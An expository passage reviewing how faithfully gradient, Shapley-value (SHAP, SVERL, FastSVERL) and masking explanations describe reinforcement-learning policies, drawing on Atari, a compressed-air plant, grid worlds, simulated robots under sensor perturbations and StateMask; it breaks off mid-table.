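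The gradient methods beat a random ranking on both pairs in every environment except Flappy Bird, where only TabularSHAP passed the masking test. Doing nothing is about ten times as common as flapping in that game. SARFA and blur were mostly no better than a random ranking in the three smaller environments. Blurring suits images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but it has no clear meaning for inputs such as a cart's speed and a pole's angle.

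The scoring also favoured methods whose scores can be negative. Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs by signed value and by absolute size, and kept the better result. SARFA and blur scores are never negative, so the two rankings were identical for those methods.

On the two image games, a gradient method had the best score in all eight comparisons, and the researchers conclude that gradient methods are significantly more faithful than perturbation methods. The Pong results are less clear. All five AUM scores lie between 0.148 and 0.169, close to the one in six that a random choice among Pong's six actions would give. SARFA and blur also had better PGI scores on Pong than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

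All four measures assess only the policy's immediate action. The researchers ran the environments only to collect states, then altered the stored states and recorded the policy's new output without feeding it back into the game. Rerunning Cart Pole with altered inputs would take little compute. One could zero the top-ranked input for a whole game and time how long the pole stays up, then do the same with the lowest-ranked input. Cheng and colleagues note that zeroing the lowest-ranked input should make little difference.

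A case from another game, Naraka: Bladepoint, comes closer to checking an explanation against behaviour. Expert players follow a left attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the trained bots attacked twice before using it. TabularSHAP attributed the missing move mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug that failed to register the bot as standing on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the bots learned the combination. The attribution pointed to the right input, though reading the inputs at that step might have exposed the same flag.

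### A compressed-air plant

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run the compressors of a tool factory. The plant has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The policy receives the tank pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of air demand for the next one, three or five steps of five seconds each. With a three-step forecast, it has seven inputs. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor. The reward is the negative sum of the energy cost and penalties for excess pressure and for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy kept the pressure below the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy than the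 factory's own controller.

For the gradient explanation, Bezold and colleagues generated $N=800$ random states and averaged the size of the derivative for each input $j$:

$$G_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right| .$$

The SHAP analysis covered 120 test states, with 1,024 random background states as the reference and the sum of all the setpoints as the output. SHAP and the gradients both ranked pressure first in every setup. The first forecast value usually came second, and the compressor levels mattered less. The rankings differed in the setup with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP put the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value and the gradients did not.

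Low pressure pushed the total output up and high pressure pushed it down, as an engineer would want. However, the total is a sum of setpoints, so if an input makes the policy shift load from one compressor to another, the changes cancel and the input receives little credit. The compressor levels are the inputs most likely to have that effect, so their low SHAP values may understate their importance.

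The researchers also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training. Compressor 1's level ranked highest, which they describe as incorrect. The ranking may well have been correct, because an untrained policy need not depend on pressure, and a faithful explanation of a bad controller should look implausible to an engineer. The change in the ranking is reassuring because an explanation should change with the policy, just as a saliency map should change when someone randomises a network's weights.

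Bezold and colleagues designed two control sequences to follow the attributions over time. In one, demand rose and fell while pressure stayed constant, and in the other, pressure followed a wave while demand stayed constant. They computed SHAP values at each time step and plotted them under the changing input. The forecast's contribution was positive while demand rose and negative when demand was low. The sequences show separate decisions in a sensible order, although the paper presents them as closed-loop trajectories. In the real plant, each setpoint changes the next pressure reading, and holding the pressure constant removes this feedback.

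They did test the policy by changing its inputs, but they measured only its immediate output. They held pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and varied the demand forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At lower pressures, the policy raised output as forecast demand rose, in jumps where it switched on another compressor. Three of the five pressures were above the limit the policy stayed within during operation, so much of the test covered states it should rarely encounter.

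None of these tests fed the altered action back into the plant. They support the claim that the policy responds to the forecast, but not the claim that anticipating demand saves energy. Replaying the recorded day with the forecast frozen at its average would test the second claim. As with the two reactors, the rankings alone are not conclusive. The network also has a memory unit, and attributions to the current state leave out the effects of earlier inputs that pass through it.

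### What an average gradient can establish

Averaging derivatives over many inputs is a standard technique for studying computer models in engineering. In their survey *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) compare such averages with the share of an output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this share obeys

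$$S_i^{\text{tot}}\le\frac{1}{\pi^2 V}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $G$ is the output and $V$ its variance. A small average squared gradient therefore rules out a large effect. The mean absolute gradient, which Bezold and colleagues used, gives a similar assurance as long as the gradient is nowhere very steep.

A large average gradient guarantees much less. For $G=x_1+0.1\sin(20\pi x_2)$, the mean absolute gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, yet $x_1$ accounts for 94% of the variance because $x_2$ adds only a small, rapid oscillation. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by gradient and by variance can differ widely in strongly nonlinear models. A policy that switches compressors on at thresholds is an obvious candidate for this mismatch, and 800 random states may also miss a steep but narrow threshold altogether.

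Bezold and colleagues averaged over random states, although the factory had supplied about 240,000 readings (two weeks at one every five seconds). Some random states may combine a pressure and compressor levels that the plant never produces. An average over the recorded states would describe how the policy behaves in operation.

Engineers need a general ranking of inputs for some decisions. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) uses gradients to rank nine kinds of feedback in a legged robot's policy, then uses that ranking to select the inputs for learning motor skills.

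### Policies that stop responding to their goal

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) uses averaged gradients to compare policies. A *goal-conditioned* policy receives a desired state $g$ as well as the current state $s$. It can learn from recordings made for other purposes through *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state that came later in a recording as if it had been the goal. The training horizon is how far ahead these goals may lie.

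Distant goals reveal less about the next action. If a robot has to place three cubes, six orders of work lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement barely indicates which cube to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for recordings from a policy that depends only on the current state,

$$I(A_t;S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)\;\le\; I(A_t;S_{t+k}\mid S_t)\qquad\text{for } k'>k,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the later state reduces uncertainty about the action.

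A policy trained on distant goals might also fail because distant goals are hard. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a planner with perfect knowledge to give every policy a sequence of nearby subgoals at a fixed distance, which made the test equally hard for all of them. Policies trained by *behavioural cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions, still became much worse as the training horizon grew, while those trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

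The researchers then measured the goal's share of the policy Jacobian by dividing the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to the goal by the sum for goal and state together. At each distance, they averaged this share over 1,024 random state–goal pairs, three training runs and the last three checkpoints of each run. For both kinds of training, the share fell at every distance, including for nearby goals, as the training horizon grew. The paper shows the shares only as curves. The share also fell when the researchers replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states, which directly weakens the link between goal and action.

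Zhou and colleagues caution that the Jacobian does not estimate mutual information. It describes local changes, whereas mutual information depends on the whole distribution of goals and actions. If a policy turns left for every goal on the left and right for every goal on the right, its derivative with respect to the goal is zero almost everywhere, even though the goal fully determines the turn. The share can also fall because the response to the state has grown.

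The strongest evidence comes from changing the Jacobian and measuring success over whole runs. The researchers started from SAW, a method that trains a teacher policy on nearby goals and a student that copies the teacher's actions on the way to distant ones. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the two policies' derivatives with respect to the state. The penalty also made the student respond more to its goal. The table gives success rates for moving one cube when other cubes may be present, and includes two simpler penalties that shrink all state derivatives.

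| Cubes on the table | SAW | Penalty on absolute size | Penalty on squared size | Matching the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 65% | 78% |
| 3 | 18% | 24% | 17% | 74% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 35% |

Matching raised success from 4% to 30% on the full set of three-cube tasks, and the gain was the same when teacher and student had identical architectures. The benefit depends on the base method. When matching was added to RIS, an older relative of SAW, success stayed at 3% on the three-cube tasks and fell from 81% to 59% with a single cube. The SAW results show that the teacher's derivatives contain information useful for control. They are weaker evidence that the goal response caused the gain, since matching also changes the response to every part of the state.

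The averaged gradients nonetheless support the claim that longer training horizons make these policies less sensitive to their goals. That claim is about policies in general, and the comparison uses the same measure at matched distances, with each average taken over many states.

Zhou and colleagues point out that moving the target should not affect a robot that has yet to grasp the cube. A policy may therefore rightly ignore the goal for most of a run and depend on it during the few steps when it sets the cube down. If the policy puts the cube in the wrong place in a single run, a low average gradient over all steps is no evidence that it ignored the goal during those final steps. Even a gradient from one of those steps would show only how the next movement responds to a small shift in the target. To find out whether the goal input caused the failure, someone would have to change that input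 and run the task again.

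## Grid worlds: explaining the action, the outcome or the predicted value

A grid world has so few squares that a researcher can calculate exactly how well an agent would perform if any of its inputs were removed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) used such worlds to argue that attributions for a policy, or for an estimate of its return, can miss what makes the agent perform well. They extended their framework, SVERL, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025).

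The extended version distinguishes three things that an attribution might explain. *Behaviour* is the action, or its probability. The *outcome* is the return the agent can expect. A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. The SHAP values for the compressed-air plant, for example, explain behaviour.

### Dividing the credit for an action

A Shapley value divides a total among the players who produced it together. Here the players are the features of the state, and $v(C)$ is the quantity to explain when only the features in the set $C$ are available. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, the share of feature $i$ is

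$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

This is the same as adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in $v$ when $i$ is added. The shares add up to $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$. A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, two features with identical effects get equal shares, and the shares for a weighted sum of two quantities are the weighted sums of the separate shares. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division has all these properties.

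Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds its way by road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. The sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows, but to calculate a Shapley value one also has to decide what it would do without an arrow or a distance. SVERL's answer is to average the policy over the states that match the remaining features:

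$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a),$$

where $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is how often an agent that follows its normal policy is in state $s'$, given those features. (For a steering angle or other continuous action, the same average applies to the policy's mean action.)

At the first junction, the arrow alone identifies the place, and so does the distance alone, so with either one the car turns right with probability 1. With neither, it could be at either junction and turns right with probability 0.5. The arrow's share is therefore

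$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.25 ,$$

and the distance gets the same.

### When a gradient gives the same answer

Suppose the action is a linear function of the features, $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and removing a feature means replacing it with its mean $m_j$. Putting feature $i$ back then changes the action by $w_i(x_i-m_i)$, whichever other features are present. Every term in the Shapley average is the same, so

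$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-m_i)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-m_i).$$

Drawing the replacement values at random from the states the agent visits gives the same result, because the average output of a linear function equals its output at the average input.

The lane-keeping rule $a=-4y-1.5\theta$ gave a steering angle of −3.4° for an offset of 0.1 m and a heading error of 2°. If the averages over the drive are 0.3 m and 0.5°, the offset gets $-4(0.1-0.3)=+0.8$ and the heading gets $-1.5(2-0.5)=-2.25$. These add up to −1.45°, the difference between −3.4° and the −1.95° that the rule gives for the average inputs. Gradient times input gave the offset −0.4. The sign is now positive because the car is closer to the centre line than usual, so its offset needs less correction than average.

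These values average to zero for each input over the whole drive. Beechey and colleagues prove that the same is true of SVERL's behaviour and prediction values when the average covers all the states the policy visits. Ranking inputs over a whole run therefore requires averaging the absolute values or choosing a different set of states.

Shapley values stop matching gradients where the policy stops being linear. The saturated reactor at 4.9 degrees has a gradient of zero, but its single input has a Shapley value of −1 when the mean reading is 0.

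### The return and the estimate of it

For the outcome, the quantity to divide is the return the agent would collect from state $s$ if it had to act there without the missing features:

$$\tilde v_s(C)=\mathbb E_\mu[G_t\mid S_t=s],\qquad \mu(s_t,a)=\begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C)&\text{if } s_t=s,\\ \pi(s_t,a)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. For a prediction, the agent acts with full information throughout, and only the person or network that estimates the return has less to go on. If $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the features, the quantity to divide is

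$$\hat v_s(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v(s').$$

In the road-sign example, each turn costs one point and reaching the destination earns 10. Turning the wrong way at the second junction ends the trip with no reward, but both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Beechey and colleagues obtain these attributions, with the arrow's share first and the distance's second:

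| Sign | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The first sign makes the car turn right, but the return is 8 whichever way it turns, so the sign contributes nothing to the outcome. The sign lowers the predicted return because it reveals that the car is at the earlier junction, where the return is 8 rather than the average of 8.5. At the second junction, a car with no information would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4. This difference of 5 is split between the arrow and the distance.

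The explanations of outcome and prediction differ even more in a noughts-and-crosses position where the agent has to block a line and both players play perfectly. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, since they determine where the agent must play. For the prediction, all nine squares get zero credit, because these players always draw and the value is therefore 0 in every position.

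Information that helps the agent can even lower its predicted return. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue contributes strongly to its next guess and to its return. But it lowers the predicted return, because two codes are still possible, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only one.

### Hiding an input for a step, in one state or for a whole run

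One of the published grids has two columns and four rows, with the square directly above the bottom left one missing. The agent observes its column $x$ and row $y$. It starts in either bottom square, loses a point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the top row. If it moves into a wall or the gap, it stays where it is and still loses a point. The best move from the bottom left square (state 1) is east, and the best move from every other square on its route is north.

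Over many normal runs, six in seven of the agent's moves are north and one in seven is east. When both coordinates are hidden, SVERL's averaged policy moves in these proportions. In state 1, the agent then needs seven attempts on average to go east, which reduces the expected return from 6 to 0. With $y$ alone, the policy is averaged over only the bottom row, and the agent goes east a third of the time.

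In the definition of the outcome, the features are hidden every time the agent visits the state being explained. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also defined a version in which they are hidden in every state for the whole run. The middle column below shows their published returns for state 1. The other two columns show the returns when the same averaged policy is used for a single step and for the whole run.

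| Available in state 1 | Hidden for one step | Hidden on every visit to state 1 | Hidden for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Column only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Row only | 5.33 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 5.14 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values of column, row | 0.76, 0.10 | 4, 2 | 4.5, 2 |

One uninformed move lowers the score by less than a point on average. Nearly all of the fall to 0 comes from the agent repeating the same mistake, so the size of the fall depends on how long the information is missing as well as how important it is. The ratio between the two coordinates' values also changes, from 8:1 to 2:1. An engineer would want the one-step values when worried about a single dropped reading and the whole-run values when worried about a broken sensor. Hiding a coordinate on every visit to one square and nowhere else shows where in the grid the information is useful,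 but it is harder to think of a fault that would do this. The same calculation works for a robot's success at a task if it is practical to rerun the robot without each set of inputs.

A feature can also have a negative share of the outcome. In the bottom right square, where the best move is north, an agent with no information has an expected return of 6.83, but one that knows only its row has 6.5. Knowing the row makes the agent more likely to go east.

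The published values for hiding features throughout the run, averaged over the states the agent visits, are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Applying the definition to the grid described in the 2025 paper gives 0.86 and 0.36. The value for $x$ is larger in both cases, but the discrepancy between the published and calculated values is unexplained.

### What a policy's gradient and a critic's gradient explain

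Many agents have a *critic*, a network that estimates the return and helps train the policy. Beechey and colleagues argue that attributions of such an estimate don't explain performance, because they don't account for how the agent would act without the feature. Their example is a grid in which the best move is always north. The estimated return for that move is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the row above, so in the bottom row the vertical coordinate $y$ gets a contribution of −0.5. Yet the agent would go north and collect the same return without knowing $y$.

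Attributions of a policy explain its decisions, but a decision may not affect the return, as at the first junction. A feature's effect on the probability of the best action is also not enough to establish its effect on the return. In one square of another grid, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best move but no more to performance, because $x$ also makes the worst move more likely.

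Both arguments apply to gradients. Take a smooth policy $\pi(s)$ with Q-values $Q(s,a)$. With subscripts for derivatives and $V(s)=Q(s,\pi(s))$, the chain rule gives

$$V_s=Q_s+Q_a\,\pi_s .$$

The policy's gradient, $\pi_s$, explains the action. A critic's gradient approximates $V_s$, which measures how the return changes when the state itself changes and the policy's input correctly reflects that change. If the state stays the same but a single reading of it is wrong, the effect on the return is $Q_a\pi_s$ times the error, as with the reactors. Differentiating $Q(s,a)$ with the action held fixed gives $Q_s$, which leaves out the policy's response at that step.

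If the critic is accurate, its gradient describes how much better or worse the agent would do from a slightly different state, so the 2023 paper goes too far in claiming that explanations of a value function have no relation to performance. The gradient doesn't describe how much the agent gains by knowing its state. In the grid with the missing square, starting in the bottom left square instead of the bottom right lowers the agent's return by one point, while knowing the column is worth four by SVERL's measure. A saliency map of a critic shows how the predicted value changes with the state, so it can reasonably highlight the score display in an Atari game. The map also depends on the critic's slope, which can be wrong even where its estimates are right, since training usually fits the estimates and not their derivatives.

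Even the correct derivative of the return may not reflect the value of information. In a one-step task with reward $-(a-s)^2$, the best policy is $a=s$. The policy's gradient is 1, but the critic's gradient is 0 because the return is always 0. Misreading $s$ by a small amount $e$ lowers the return by only $e^2$, so the derivative of the return with respect to $e$ is also 0 at $e=0$. But if $s$ is 0 on average and the agent has to act without seeing it, the agent will choose 0 and lose 9 points when $s$ is 3. This last derivative is 0 whenever a smooth policy is optimal and its action is not at a limit, because the return is then flat around the chosen action ($Q_a=0$). As a policy gets closer to optimal, a gradient of the outcome therefore gives less information about which inputs the policy needs.

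### Which states stand in for the missing information

SVERL's averages use only states that the agent visits, so in the road-sign example they cannot distinguish a car that reads only the arrow from one that can use either the arrow or the distance. Both cars behave identically at the two junctions, and both features get 0.25.

The main alternative replaces each missing feature with values drawn from all visited states, regardless of the features that remain. If the arrow is missing, a car that reads only the arrow then turns right half the time, whatever the distance, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For the outcome at the second junction, the arrow gets 5 and the distance gets 0, instead of 2.5 each. Gradients also give zero to an input the network never uses, because the derivative with respect to that input is zero.

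Beechey and colleagues prefer to use only visited states, because mixing features can produce combinations that never occur, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, and a policy's response to these may mean little. They also think trained networks rarely ignore an input altogether. Both methods are legitimate. Averaging over matching states measures how informative a feature is about the action, while independent replacement measures how much the network uses it. Independent replacement comes closer to action-level faithfulness, although, like deletion tests, it can produce unrealistic inputs.

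The explanation also assumes that an agent lacking information follows the averaged policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest possible match to the original, measured by the mean squared error in action probabilities. Using it keeps the explanation tied to the policy under study, whereas a policy retrained without the feature might solve the task differently. The result does not establish what the deployed network would do if a sensor failed, because that depends on whether the network receives a zero, a frozen value or noise.

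The grid with the missing square shows how artificial the averaged policy can be. An agent following it keeps trying to go north from state 1 and never uses its failure to move to work out where it is. The policy's action probabilities are also averaged over normal runs, in which the agent spends a seventh of its steps in state 1. With both coordinates hidden for the whole run, the agent would spend half its steps there, and averaging over those visits instead would make it go east far more often. Averaging continuous actions can be worse. If a car passes obstacles on the left in half of the matching states and on the right in the other half, its average steering angle points straight ahead. The outcome explanation would then attribute to the missing feature a crash that neither version of the policy would cause.

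Exact Shapley values can still lead to wrong conclusions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed much more to its performance than its $x$ coordinate, and gave a plausible explanation based on the risk of attempting a pickup in the wrong place. They later found that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They now say their discussion considered only some combinations of features, while a Shapley value averages over all of them. Both papers advise treating an interpretation of the values as a hypothesis to test.

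### The cost, and a learned approximation

The exact calculation averages over the states for every subset of features. This takes on the order of $2^n|\mathcal S|$ operations per explanation, where $n$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The largest exact example in the 2025 framework paper is a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which comes to roughly 11 billion operations. Even for this game, the researchers had to estimate the returns by playing out sampled games.

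Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to do most of this work, in a method called FastSVERL. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to output the policy's action probabilities. Because several states look the same once masked, the best it can do under a squared-error penalty is to output their average, which is exactly $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. For outcomes, a second network learns the expected return when the agent uses those averaged probabilities in the state to be explained. A final network learns the Shapley values $\phi_i$ by minimising

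$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

over random states and subsets, with larger weights for very small and very large subsets. A correction then spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the shares add up to the right total. After training, the network produces the values for a new state in a single pass.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the accuracy for outcomes on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also calculate the exact answers. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. This is good for large contributions, but a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, as large as the row's whole one-step share in the grid above. Errors also carried over from one network to the next, so Shapley values learned from approximate averages were less accurate than those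 learned from exact ones. Replacing the first network with a single randomly chosen matching state at each update avoided this for behaviour and halved the training time. It saved little time for outcomes, where learning the returns takes most of the computation.

In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but depended little on the number of features. The largest version of Mastermind had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, yet training for behaviour converged after about two million updates. In one Mastermind example, the approximation credited the three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and gave almost nothing to the empty rows. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate the exact values to check it. A low training loss for the final network shows only that it has learned to explain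 the other networks' approximations.

Beechey and Şimşek have not proved that the network for returns converges, and they have not tested the explanations on users. If the agent can no longer interact with its environment, the networks must learn from old data. In Mastermind, reweighting this data to resemble the current policy reduced the errors, but the results were still less accurate than with fresh data. All these tests used discrete states. When states are continuous, as they are for a walking robot, an agent may never visit two states with the same value for any feature. Computing the averages then requires a learned model of which states to group together, which Beechey and Şimşek leave to future work.

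## Simulated locomotion and language-model agents: what decides the outcome of a run

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so researchers cannot average over all its states as they can in a grid world. But in a simulator they can run the robot thousands of times with altered sensor readings or actions and record its return. They can use these runs to test whether a quantity measured at one step predicts the outcome of a run.

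### Changing the action most and harming the run most

Several of these experiments come from research on robustness, which measures how much harm small sensor errors can do. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an adversary alters the policy's observations within a fixed bound but leaves the true state unchanged. The false readings in the two reactors were errors of this kind.

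One way to choose the errors is to look for those that change the current action most, which a search can do by following the policy's gradients. If each input may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, and the policy has one output and is linear over that range, the largest possible change is

$$\epsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s_j}\right| .$$

For small errors, then, the size of the change depends on the same derivatives that a gradient explanation reports.

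*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains an adversary on whole runs. The robot's policy stays fixed and is treated as part of the adversary's environment. At each step the adversary receives the true state, picks a false reading within the bound, and earns the negative of the robot's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the adversary without access to the policy's gradients.

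The table gives average returns over 50 runs for four simulated robots. The errors affect every step and have the same bound within each row. Training for the "smoothed" policies included an extra penalty that kept their actions similar for similar observations.

| Robot | Policy | No errors | Random errors | Errors that change the current action most | Errors from the whole-run adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
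| Hopper | standard | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Hopper | smoothed | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | standard | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | smoothed | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | standard | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| Ant | smoothed | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | standard | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | smoothed | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,028 |

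The immediate change in the action does carry some information about the return. Errors chosen to maximise this change reduced the standard policies' returns by 36% to 74%, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they did far more harm than random errors. On Walker2d they were hardly worse than random errors, given that returns varied by more than 1,000 from run to run. The whole-run adversary reduced every standard policy's return by at least 76% and made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards.

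The smoothed policies show most clearly how a step-level measure can fail. On HalfCheetah, the errors that changed the action most had almost no effect on the return, and on Ant the return was higher with them than without. An engineer who tested only those errors would conclude that sensor errors of this size are harmless to both robots. The whole-run adversary found errors within the same bound that reduced the return by 17% and 41%.

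The gap has the same source as in the reactors. Maximising the change in the action ignores how much that action affects the return, so it may produce a large movement of a joint at a moment when the joint's position hardly matters. The whole-run adversary can also use one error to bring the robot into a position where the next error does more harm. (Errors guided by the gradient of a critic did even less harm to the standard policies than those guided by the action.)

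Smoothing the policy further does not solve the problem. On Hopper, no penalty strength produced a policy that matched those Zhang and colleagues trained against the whole-run adversary, and the strongest penalty lowered the return to 1,436 even when there were no errors. They also built a grid world in which the agent follows a table of actions instead of a neural network. Shifting its observed position by one square at a time repeatedly sent it into a trap. The weakness came from how the actions combined over the run, and a table of actions has no gradient that could reveal it.

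These studies tested robustness and did not score any explanations. An adversary picks the worst errors for all inputs at once, whereas an explanation ranks the inputs. A ranking could be useful even if the worst-case errors differ. The comparison also slightly favours the whole-run adversary, because the researchers tried several settings for it and reported the lowest return. Still, the results are strong evidence against using the size of an immediate change in action as a substitute for its effect on the return.

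### How far ahead a derivative can predict

Metz and colleagues found that derivatives grew explosively in untrained policies. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the growth in trained policies. They trained three policies for each combination of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) and seven simulated tasks. From 20 starting states per policy, they followed changes of 0.0001 units over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small. The average growth rate gives the Lyapunov exponents.

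On all four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", every algorithm produced policies with a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents, a combination that Young and Pugeault classify as chaos. On the three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents and Dreamer had small positive ones. With no control, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the positive exponents depended on the policies as well as the robots' bodies. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists the policy, damping and the number of controlled joints among the factors that determine the exponent.

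The exponents for Dreamer give an estimate of how long a first-order prediction stays accurate. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the measured exponent. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Task | Average return | Largest exponent per step | Steps for a change to double | Steps to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 28 | 370 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 | 273 |
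| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 | 68 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 | 57 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 | 55 |

At the growth rate for Walker Walk, the derivative of the final state with respect to the first would be about $10^{70}$ after 1,000 steps. No joint can move that far, so the derivative stops predicting anything long before then. Making the initial change ten times smaller delays this failure by only 14 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a small change is guaranteed to alter the discounted return at most proportionally only if the growth exponent is below about 0.01. Dreamer exceeded this on all seven tasks.

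Chaotic movement can still produce a steady return. The walker with the highest exponent earned 973 out of 1,000 for standing. On the three simpler tasks, Young and Pugeault found that differences in reward died out even under Dreamer, whose policies kept moving within a region of high reward without settling at a point. On the walker and cheetah tasks, differences in reward grew along with differences in movement. For a SAC policy on Walker Walk, tilting the torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start made the rewards visibly different after about 50 steps and changed the total.

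The amount of chaos also depends on training. Young and Pugeault added a penalty for actions whose outcomes Dreamer's learned model could not predict consistently. This lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent on six of the seven tasks but made it negative on only one. A first-order explanation of these walkers can therefore cover a few dozen steps at most. Explaining a whole run requires making a change of realistic size and comparing many runs.

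### Finding the steps where the action matters

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use this approach to find the steps that matter for the return. They train a second network, the mask, that observes the state and decides whether the agent acts normally ($m_t=0$) or takes a random action ($m_t=1$). If $\bar\pi$ is the original agent, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent combined with the mask, and $\eta$ is the expected return, training solves

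$$\min_\theta\;\big|\eta(\pi_\theta)-\eta(\bar\pi)\big|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E[m_t]\ge c .$$

The constraint requires the mask to randomise at least a share $c$ of the steps. Without it, the mask could keep the return unchanged by never randomising any. After training, the importance of a step is the probability that the mask does not randomise its action.

As with the whole-run adversary, the agent is treated as part of the environment, but the mask learns to interfere as much as possible without hurting the agent's performance. The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, not its weights or gradients. In ten games, the masked agent's expected return differed from the original agent's by 5% on average and 15% at most. In Pong, the mask marked frames as important when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and unimportant when it was moving away.

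The fidelity test re-executes the game. The researchers take a recorded run, select the stretch of consecutive steps that an explanation ranks highest, and replay the run up to its start. The agent then acts at random until the stretch ends and plays normally afterwards. *RICE*, a 2024 follow-up, gives the score as

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d$ is the average change in return, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $L$ the length of the run. If randomising a tenth of the run causes half of the largest possible change, the score is $\log 5$, or 1.6. A score of 0 means that the damage was only in proportion to the length of the stretch.

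StateMask scored higher than EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP in all the games. EDGE fits a statistical model that predicts the final reward from recorded runs. Value-max ranks steps by the agent's estimate of future reward, and LazyMDP ranks them by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average over actions. None of the four methods differentiates the policy with respect to its inputs, so the comparison provides no evidence about gradient explanations.

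The test favours StateMask, because the mask learned from the same kind of interference that the test applies. A second experiment matches the mask's training less closely. The researchers used each explanation to choose 10% of the steps in a run, interfered with the agent at those steps, and measured the fall in its win rate over 500 games.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP |
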